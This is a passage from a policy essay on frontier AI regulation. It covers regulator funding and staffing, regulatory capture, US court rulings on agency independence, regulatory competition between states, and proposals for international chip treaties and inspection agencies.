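Most of the AI Office's employees don't work on frontier safety. Stan reports that its evaluation unit had 36 employees in July, while the Commission says the safety unit has more than 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. These are probably slightly different counts of the same people. The safety and compliance units together employ 71, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). They would still have far fewer than the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends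 by 2030, according to Christoph.

CAISI has much less money. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) says Congress allocated CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, though the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million.

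Britain gives its AI Security Institute five to eight times as much as the United States gives its counterpart, CAISI, even though the British institute doesn't regulate anyone. But the science ministry, DSIT, plans to keep the institute's budget at £60 million a year until 2030, down from £66 million, so inflation will reduce its real value while the number of models grows.

A frontier regulator can be smaller than the FDA, which oversees food as well as medicines and deals with thousands of companies. The inspection teams and release reviews in the earlier examples would need about 300 people. If each cost $400,000 a year and the regulator spent another $200 million on computing, the total would be $320 million a year. Six developers sharing that equally would pay about $53 million each, which is less than 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion.

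### Fees, salaries and computers

Regulators often fund themselves by charging the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget through fees, and the FDA almost half. Fees make it harder for legislators to weaken a regulator by cutting its budget, but they can also make the regulator too eager to please the companies that pay them.

Drug companies began paying review fees in 1992, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, who also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, studied the effects with two colleagues. Their paper, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data.

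Banking has a worse example in the Office of Thrift Supervision, which got up to 15% of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual. Banks could choose a different regulator by changing their charter, so the office had reason to fear losing its largest customer. A Senate investigation found that the office had been far too lenient with Washington Mutual before the bank failed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. If six AI developers funded a regulator equally, each would supply about 17% of its budget. The law should therefore set the fee by a formula, and no developer should be able to avoid it by choosing another regulator.

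Money alone won't fill the posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the Office was advertising jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The Office's employees must also be EU citizens, and hiring takes so long that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

Britain's AI Security Institute pays more than the civil service usually does, considers nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and avoids much of the normal bureaucracy. It says it now has more than 100 technical staff, and at least two people left the EU's AI Office for it in 2025. No government will match the companies' best offers, but Britain has shown that a government can recruit technical staff without doing so. The EU could probably gain more by hiring faster and relaxing its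 citizenship rule than by raising salaries slightly.

Governments can also borrow experts. A researcher on secondment from a developer knows current methods but will probably want to go back, so the regulator shouldn't let that person judge the developer or its rivals. Universities and non-profit evaluators such as METR are safer sources.

A regulator also needs its own computing budget. An earlier example required 30,000 trials to check whether a model attacks outside systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If each trial cost $20, the check would cost $600,000, and CAISI's $10 million would pay for only 16 such checks even if it spent nothing on staff. Anthropic has promised government testers some computing power, which is useful, but testers who depend on a developer's generosity may hesitate to ask for an expensive experiment that could embarrass it.

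### Why the staff must come before the crisis

Officials can pass an emergency rule in a day, but training a team to test models takes longer. According to Bullock, the June action against Anthropic apparently caught the government by surprise, and it had to scramble to respond. A key question was whether other models could do what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, after the order. A permanent team that tested every leading model as it came out would probably have already had most of the answer.

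Such a team would also know whom to call at each company and which of the company's claims had proved wrong. New recruits need months to learn this. If a developer keeps releasing four models every seven weeks, it will release about 30 in 2027, while the AI Office is filling its 40 posts.

Some of the spending on experts will look wasteful if the worst dangers never appear. But a regulator without them harms the public even when models are safe, because officials who can't tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one must either ignore both or block both.

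### How companies win over a regulator

Regulatory capture seldom requires bribery. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants because each company has much more at stake than each member of the public. Frontier AI is an extreme case because the industry consists of about half a dozen very rich companies.

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried most that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. These are experts'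 opinions about how companies influence policy and don't measure how much influence the companies have.

Companies' control of information is especially hard to avoid because much of the relevant research takes place inside them. An official who wants to know whether a precaution is feasible will often have to ask a company that would rather not pay for it. A regulator can reduce this dependence by asking several developers the same question and funding outside researchers to check the answers.

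Recruitment between regulators and AI companies is a more mixed risk. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Banning such people would leave the institute much less competent. The job an official hopes to get next may matter more than the last one. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lawyers who later joined law firms had mostly been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show off their skill.

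Either effect might occur at a regulator of AI models. A long ban on joining the industry would deter many good candidates. It would be better to bar officials for a year from joining a company whose models they had personally judged, and to pay them during that year.

Governments can also weaken a regulator's independence by telling it to help the industry it oversees. The European Commission's AI Office must both enforce the rules and promote an "innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". According to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026), NIST, CAISI's parent agency, exists to promote American innovation and competitiveness. NIST would spend part of the funding increase requested for CAISI on "global adoption of American AI". A tester with that goal has a reason to understate the faults of American models.

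### What the 1974 nuclear split cured

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the US Atomic Energy Commission conflicting duties to promote reactors and regulate their safety. At hearings that began in 1972, experts from the commission's laboratories said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work in a serious accident. Critics accused the commission of playing down such doubts to keep reactor projects moving. In 1974, Congress split the commission. A research agency that later became part of the Energy Department took over promotion, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible only for safety.

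The split removed a conflict of interest, because the officials who licensed a reactor were no longer responsible for the industry's growth. But many of them had come from the old commission and kept its habits. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and nobody had made sure other operators learned from it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old commission's promotional attitude still influenced the regulator.

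The problem recurred a generation later at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In 2001 the regulator's staff suspected cracks at the top of the reactor and wanted it shut for inspection by the end of the year, but they let the owner run it until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid, leaving only a liner about a centimetre thick. The regulator's inspector general concluded that officials had delayed the shutdown largely to save the company money. By then no law required them to promote nuclear power, so making the regulator a separate agency does not by itself prevent capture.

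Many supporters of nuclear power think the split created the opposite bias. People blame a safety agency for accidents but not for useful plants that never get built, so it may reject too many. Congress partly accepted this argument in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the commission to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. An AI regulator should likewise count a model's benefits when it decides whether a risk is justified, and another office should handle exports and subsidies.

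The split also did little to protect the regulator from the White House. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the regulator's commissioners, without giving a cause.

### When the government is the danger

Whoever controls releases also controls who gets the most capable models first. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and makes the Democrats wait. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving a model from a rival company in which the president's family had invested. Officials might privately demand changes to a model's answers on political topics as a condition of release. Nobody has shown that any of this has happened. But the administration hasn't published its framework for covered models, so outsiders would struggle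 to find out.

Published criteria would make abuse easier to prove. For example, if the test were whether a model gives more help with a cyberattack than models already on sale, a blocked company could show that its rival's approved model gave the same help. Officials should also have to write down their reasons when they issue an order. US courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, a rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), so officials couldn't easily substitute a better reason later.

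A time limit helps too, but a company with $30 billion in annual revenue could lose more than $1 billion in two weeks. A court therefore needs to be able to hear the case within days and read classified evidence in private.

A regulator's favours are harder to police than its punishments, because a company that benefits from a favour won't sue. Officials should have to publish approvals as well as refusals, with the reasons for each and a list of who got early access. An inspector general could check any classified parts of these records.

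The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override restrictions. The Supreme Court made this difficult in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which struck down a power that let one chamber of Congress cancel an executive decision. To cancel a restriction now, Congress would have to pass a law, and the president who imposed the restriction could veto it. A more effective design would make every restriction lapse after a few months unless Congress voted to extend it. A president could still protect the public in an emergency, but couldn't keep a company off the market indefinitely without Congress's support.

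### Can Congress protect the regulator from the president?

The United States usually protected a regulator's independence by appointing several commissioners whom the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The administration told her that her service was "inconsistent with" its priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

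On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). It treated writing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing companies as executive power. A frontier AI regulator would do at least two of these, so Congress probably can't stop a president from dismissing its leaders.

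The Court made an exception the same day for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld removal protection for the central bank's governors by five votes to four, citing the founders' view that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference" (quoted in Troutman Energy Report, *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies*, 2026). The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy should get this treatment. An AI regulator has no comparable history, so copying the Federal Reserve's structure probably wouldn't secure the same protection.

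Lower-ranking staff may be vulnerable too, because the Court left open whether a president can directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint. Legal scholar Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the Court notably mentioned no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them. An engineer who could be fired over an unwelcome test result might hesitate to report it.

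Congress can still control how an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to approve a decision. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to restrict a model. A president who wanted to punish a company by restricting its model would have to persuade at least one opposition member. Dismissing both opposition members would leave three members, too few to restrict any model.

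The same rule would let a president who opposed regulation disable the commission by dismissing two people. Congress could reduce this risk by letting one official impose a restriction for two weeks and requiring four votes only to extend it. The president could abuse this temporary power, but a dangerous model wouldn't stay on the market just because the commission had empty seats. The Senate could refuse to confirm replacements who seemed likely to obey the president.

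### What the courts will accept

For 40 years, US courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* (Gluck et al.) explains that judges now use their own "independent judgment".

Congress can still leave a decision to an agency. When it does, courts check that the agency has stayed within the law's limits and acted reasonably (Center for Progressive Reform, 2026). People disagree about how clearly the law must grant that discretion. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* argues that it must do so expressly, and cites a federal appeals judge who agrees. In January, a Justice Department lawyer said that appeals courts had mostly continued to uphold agencies'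 interpretations (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). The department defends agencies in court, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

The safest response is to draft the law carefully. If a law lets officials block a model that poses an "unacceptable risk" without elaborating, a judge may decide what those words mean. If the law instead covers risks that "the agency determines to be unacceptable" after weighing a list of factors, a judge would mostly check whether officials had considered those factors and reached a reasonable conclusion. *Loper Bright* also protects developers. For example, a court hearing a challenge to the June export order would not have had to accept the Commerce Department's definition of an export.

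The Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many civil cases, also limits how agencies can impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC couldn't impose penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings. Some lawyers feared that many other agencies would lose their power to fine.

The Court partly eased that fear on 4 June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one, because the company could refuse to pay until the government proved its case to a jury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the order was acceptable because the company owed no interest and faced no penalty for refusing, the agency couldn't hold the unpaid order against it elsewhere, and the jury didn't have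 to accept any of the agency's findings.

An AI regulator could copy this approach, but it would be slow to impose fines, especially if a jury had to decide whether a developer's tests were good enough. An order to suspend a model or repair a safeguard is probably easier to defend without a jury, because it prevents harm instead of punishing it, and judges have traditionally granted such orders themselves.

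The procedure gives the president another way to help a friend. Under the communications law, only the Justice Department can sue to collect an unpaid penalty, and it may decide not to. Congress could let the AI regulator sue by itself, but since *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss whoever decides whether to sue. State attorneys general don't work for the president, which is another reason to let them enforce the federal rules.

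## What would stop states from competing by weaker rules?

A national regulator can bind only companies that operate or sell in its country, so countries with weaker rules can undo much of its work. Developers might move away or withhold their products, foreign competitors might overtake them, and people at home might switch to foreign models with downloadable weights. A government that fears these losses may weaken its own rules, and if others do the same, the result is a race to the bottom.

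### Would developers leave?

Companies sometimes withhold products from places whose rules they dislike. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) out of the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. Apple delayed several AI features there the same year. But Meta was mainly worried about privacy law and Apple about competition law, so neither case shows how a developer would react to a safety rule.

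Threats to leave are weaker evidence. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. Earlier that spring, OpenAI had switched off ChatGPT in Italy after the privacy regulator objected to its use of personal data. OpenAI made some changes and restored the service after about four weeks.

A developer that sells in Europe would still be subject to the AI Act if it moved its headquarters, but the move could help it escape a rule that covers only training or internal use inside a country's borders. Belfield worries that a country could set itself up as a "compute haven", like a tax haven, and mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers without effective frontier regulation.

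A government can close much of this gap by making access to its market depend on how a developer trains and uses its models everywhere. The FDA does something similar when it inspects foreign factories that make medicines for American patients.

### The pull of a large market

Suppose a developer has $30 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from Europe, and a 20% profit margin. Leaving Europe would cost it $1.2 billion a year in profit, so it should accept European rules that cost less than that. A country that supplied 1% of its revenue could impose only $60 million a year in costs before the developer would do better to leave, so small countries need to act as a bloc to impose costlier rules.

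A large market's rules can also spread abroad. After the EU tightened its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems to comply and had no reason to run a second, weaker system elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise Christoph's argument that this is less likely for AI, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving Europeans full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, since the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda, whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, thinks the EU's Code of Practice already has this effect outside the EU, because its safety measures apply to the model and customising one for each market would be expensive.

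I think whether one state's rules protect people in other states depends on the measure. If European law makes a developer protect its model weights better, everyone is safer because the weights are harder to steal. But a developer can easily turn on a filter for dangerous requests in Paris and leave it off in Houston.

Politics may matter more than costs. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, also cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that Europe could once regulate foreign technology companies because few people paid attention, and that this is no longer true. When the EU fined Google almost €3 billion in a competition case in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. Google would rather pay a fine than leave Europe, but the threat of tariffs could make the Commission hesitate to fine the next company.

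So far, the rules have become more alike. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six US state bills and the EU's Code, and found four duties in all of them: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. That doesn't look like a race to the bottom, but these are mostly things that leading developers already did, and the more demanding bills failed. Legislators in both California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their bills. Fear of losing companies to other states could explain that, but so could ordinary lobbying.

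### Would rivals abroad gain ground?

In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has called the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. This argument is serious because a careful country that falls behind a careless one loses influence over the technology and is still exposed to the danger.

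How much of its lead a country loses depends on the rule. With enough reviewers, a 45-day review before release delays each model but doesn't slow the pace of releases, so the lead over Chinese models shrinks by about six weeks and then stops shrinking. If a rule instead paused training for 45 days in every generation, the losses would add up to six months after four generations.

Some safety rules help a country compete. A law that makes model weights harder to steal protects the country's lead, because a rival that steals them catches up at once. Chip controls may also delay rivals by more than a review delays the country's own developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses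 all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

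The report shows that many businesses can easily replace an American model with a Chinese one. It doesn't show that safety rules cause them to switch, because the United States has few such rules and the main attraction is price. The fees in the earlier example, about $53 million a year for each developer, would hardly affect prices. Safeguards that often block harmless requests could drive away more customers than the fees would.

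Foreign open models weaken a national regulator more directly when they have dangerous abilities. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7, for example, could find the same software flaws as Fable, and officials can't withdraw an open model the way they withdrew Fable.

A national rule on frontier models therefore mostly delays the spread of dangerous abilities until a foreign developer publishes a model that has them. A delay of a few months is still valuable if governments and companies use it to strengthen their defences. To stop developers from publishing dangerous weights at all, a government needs the cooperation of the countries where those developers work.

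### Two states, strict or lax

An example shows why that cooperation is difficult. Two states each choose strict or lax rules for their developers. If both are strict, each gets a payoff of 3. If both are lax, each gets 2, because the added danger outweighs their companies' faster progress. If one is lax and the other strict, the lax state gets 4 and the strict one gets 1.

| This state's choice | Payoff if the other is strict | Payoff if the other is lax |
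|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 1 |
| Lax | 4 | 2 |
| Lax, if strict states exclude lax ones from their markets | 2 | 2 |

Without exclusion, a state does better with lax rules whatever its neighbour does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the neighbour is strict, and 2 instead of 1 if the neighbour is lax. Both states therefore end up lax with 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were strict.

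Now suppose that strict states shut lax ones out of their markets, which lowers a lax state's payoff by 2. A state that undercuts a strict neighbour then gets only 2, so it does better by staying strict. But a state whose neighbour is lax still gets 2 by being lax and only 1 by being strict. Mutual laxity is therefore also stable, because neither state gains by becoming strict first.

Whether a state risks being strict depends on how likely it thinks the other is to be strict. If that probability is *q*, strictness is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) on average and laxity is worth 2, so strictness is better only if *q* is above one half. If excluding a lax neighbour also lowers the strict state's payoff by 0.5, because it loses useful products, *q* has to be above 60%. The strict state will then be tempted not to carry out its threat of exclusion, which makes the threat less believable.

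The states could solve this with a treaty that requires each to be strict only if both sign. Each gets 3 if both sign. Otherwise both stay lax and get 2, so signing can't leave a state worse off. Exclusion from the market then removes the reason to cheat after both have signed.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined. It also restricted members' trade in these chemicals with non-members. Eventually every UN member joined, and the economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives the trade restrictions much of the credit. But companies found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, and no government thought its military future depended on them, as governments might with frontier AI.

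A treaty can also be delayed if too many countries must ratify it first. The 1996 ban on nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries and has still not taken effect. An AI treaty should take effect once enough countries have joined that being left out would hurt the others.

### Four proposed arrangements

In the example, everyone can see whether a state is strict. In practice, somebody has to check, and there are four main proposals for how to do it.

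| | Members | What members check | How | Penalty for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified jurisdictions | Any country whose rules are good enough | Whether a country's laws and regulator meet a common standard | Audits of the country's oversight | Other members refuse its AI products and can stop selling it chips |
| Inspection agency | Probably US allies at first | Whether companies and data centres follow common safeguards | Documents, remote monitoring, later site visits | A public finding, unless a chip treaty adds more |
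| Chip treaty | Chip-making countries first, then countries that buy from them | Where advanced chips are, and whether the buyer follows the agency's safeguards | A registry, random audits, security features in chips | No more advanced chips |
| Joint allied project | The US, its allies and leading companies | What the shared project trains | Members' own staff, with joint approval of large training runs | Loss of access to the project |

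#### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of inspecting individual companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified countries.

Aviation has a similar system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries' aviation regulators meet international standards. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until the country regained its rating in 2023. This gave the airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator at home, and the FAA didn't have to inspect every Mexican aircraft.

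AI products are harder to stop at a border than aircraft. If engineers used an uncertified model to help design a car, customs officers would have no way to tell. A ban only on offering the model itself or services built directly on it would be easier to enforce.

An international body might also be lenient with its most powerful members. Trager and colleagues partly model their proposed AI organisation on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. In 2016 the task force rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the true owners of companies, but it never put the country on its public list of problem jurisdictions. An AI organisation might be just as reluctant to decertify the United States or China.

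Most countries would fail a demanding test today because they don't legally require developers to evaluate their models. Even existing rules are hard to compare, since California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct equivalent in EU law.

#### An inspection agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would set standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help countries share the benefits of AI. It could begin by comparing what companies publish with their promises and with government test results. Later it could monitor chips remotely and send inspectors.

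Offering benefits would give countries without a frontier developer a reason to join. Promoting AI could conflict with the agency's safety work, as promoting nuclear power did at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The conflict would be smaller if the agency promoted training and access in poorer countries and took no part in selling any developer's products.

Critics object that governments don't agree on the dangers of AI the way they did on those of nuclear weapons, and that software is intangible. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence of the dangers, and that frontier training needs tangible buildings, chips and electricity. The second reply is stronger, because testers have since gathered a lot of evidence and governments still disagree about what to do.

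The IAEA also shows how slowly such an agency can develop. Countries founded it in 1957 but agreed on its model for broad inspections only in the early 1970s. Its penalties depend on politics too, because it reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Belfield expects the AI agency to start without China because of general hostility, China's objections to US chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage.

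#### A treaty on chips

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards, which gives the IAEA's inspections more force. Similarly, under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the new agency found compliant.

An agreement to cut off chip sales to countries with weaker rules could start with few members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain, and some steps in making a chip have only one to three suppliers worldwide. The penalty would also hurt quickly, since chips go out of date within a few years and a country can't stockpile chips that haven't been released. A country that returned to compliance could buy again.

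The treaty would have less power over China, which already can't buy the best US chips. According to Bessent, the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier product, and Chinese companies have ordered few while they try to build their own supply. Bessent thinks they are probably many years behind, though as a US official he has reasons to say so. To persuade China to accept inspections, the treaty's members would have to offer better chips, which Congress would probably resist.

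The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also failed to stop countries willing to go without its benefits. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many countries resent that the treaty lets five states keep their weapons, and a chip treaty run by the countries that already lead in AI would attract similar complaints.

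#### A joint allied project

Under Belfield's last proposal, the United States and its allies would move their frontier training into a shared project, a partnership between governments and companies such as Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The allies could include Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. They would help pay for the project, and some would contribute chip factories, researchers or cheap electricity.

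If members did all their frontier training in facilities they ran together, they wouldn't need to inspect one another's training. Chips could be designed to start a large run only after every member had approved it. The obvious penalty for breaking the rules would be expulsion. The F-35 fighter programme, which Belfield uses as a model, removed Turkey in 2019 after it bought a Russian air defence system.

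Belfield thinks a joint project would be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than a private or purely national one, but the least feasible of the three. Rising costs were expected to push companies towards a joint project, but so far companies have found the money themselves. A joint project would also do nothing to restrain China. Chinese leaders might reasonably see a single American-led project as a threat and speed up their own.

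### What chips and data centres can reveal

Three of these proposals rely partly on computing hardware because it is hard to hide. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in US state laws. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. With 100,000 chips, the run would take

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds,

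or about 29 days. Including servers and cooling, it would use roughly 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site that large.

Inspectors could also check whether chips are where their owners say they are. Belfield suggests a registry that would need reports from only six companies at first, including Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. If a country had secretly diverted 2% of its million registered chips, an inspector who asked to see 200 at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98^200).

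A chip could also prove its location remotely by answering a coded message from a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. This works only if nobody has extracted the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server.

Inspecting hardware reveals much less about how chips are used than about where they are. Developers use the same kinds of chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. A banned customer on another continent can use a chip that is in the right building. Inspections of hardware also can't show whether the developer tested a model properly, whether the model deceives its users or whether engineers ignored a warning. To learn that, inspectors need access to records, staff and models, as national supervisors do.

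Some chips also never enter the registry, such as those a country makes for itself. And as algorithms improve, smaller data centres can train dangerous models. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a training run that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25 in a little over three years. Inspectors would then have to watch many more data centres, most of them doing ordinary work.

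Governments could require chips that enforce limits as well as report. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a signed permit, or it might be unable to connect to enough other chips for a large training run. These features would make cheating much harder, but every buyer would be giving somebody else the power to shut down its computers. China would probably refuse, and some US allies might too.

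### Where diplomacy stands

None of these arrangements exists, and the talks between the United States and China are far more modest. Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and they expect to meet again in December at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

In September the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI regularly and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, but said analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify using the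 channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The channel could still be useful. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the US government can only explain incidents it knows about, and OpenAI itself was slow to notice the Medicare breach. The channel would work much better if both countries required developers to monitor their agents and report incidents.

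Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. That account doesn't mention a military agreement, and neither side's account mentions inspections or a duty on developers.

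The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, requires a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new curbs would test the truce between the two countries.

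The rule uses the same leverage as Belfield's chip treaty but has no safety condition. A Chinese developer can't regain access by accepting inspections or protecting its weights. The rule may slow Chinese developers, but it gives them no new reason to be careful.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

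The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, its declarations aren't legally binding, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, isn't a member. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations". Countries could therefore agree that humans must stay in control of AI and still have no reliable way to check whether humans are in control.

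The Compact would do the most good if it included a few duties that outsiders can verify, such as a deadline for telling another country that a model has attacked its computers.

### Can rivals agree without trusting each other?

Many people doubt, with good reason, that the United States and China could ever rely on each other's promises about AI. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors, and when governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against them to protect their trade secrets. AI developers would also worry about their trade secrets, and inspectors from a rival country could be spies.

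Countries have made agreements with enemies they didn't trust. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles and checked compliance mainly with satellites, so neither had to let the other's inspectors in. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and allow inspections, and by 1991 they had eliminated almost 2,700. AI models are much harder to count than missiles, so these agreements are a better precedent for limits on large data centres than for limits on what a model can do.

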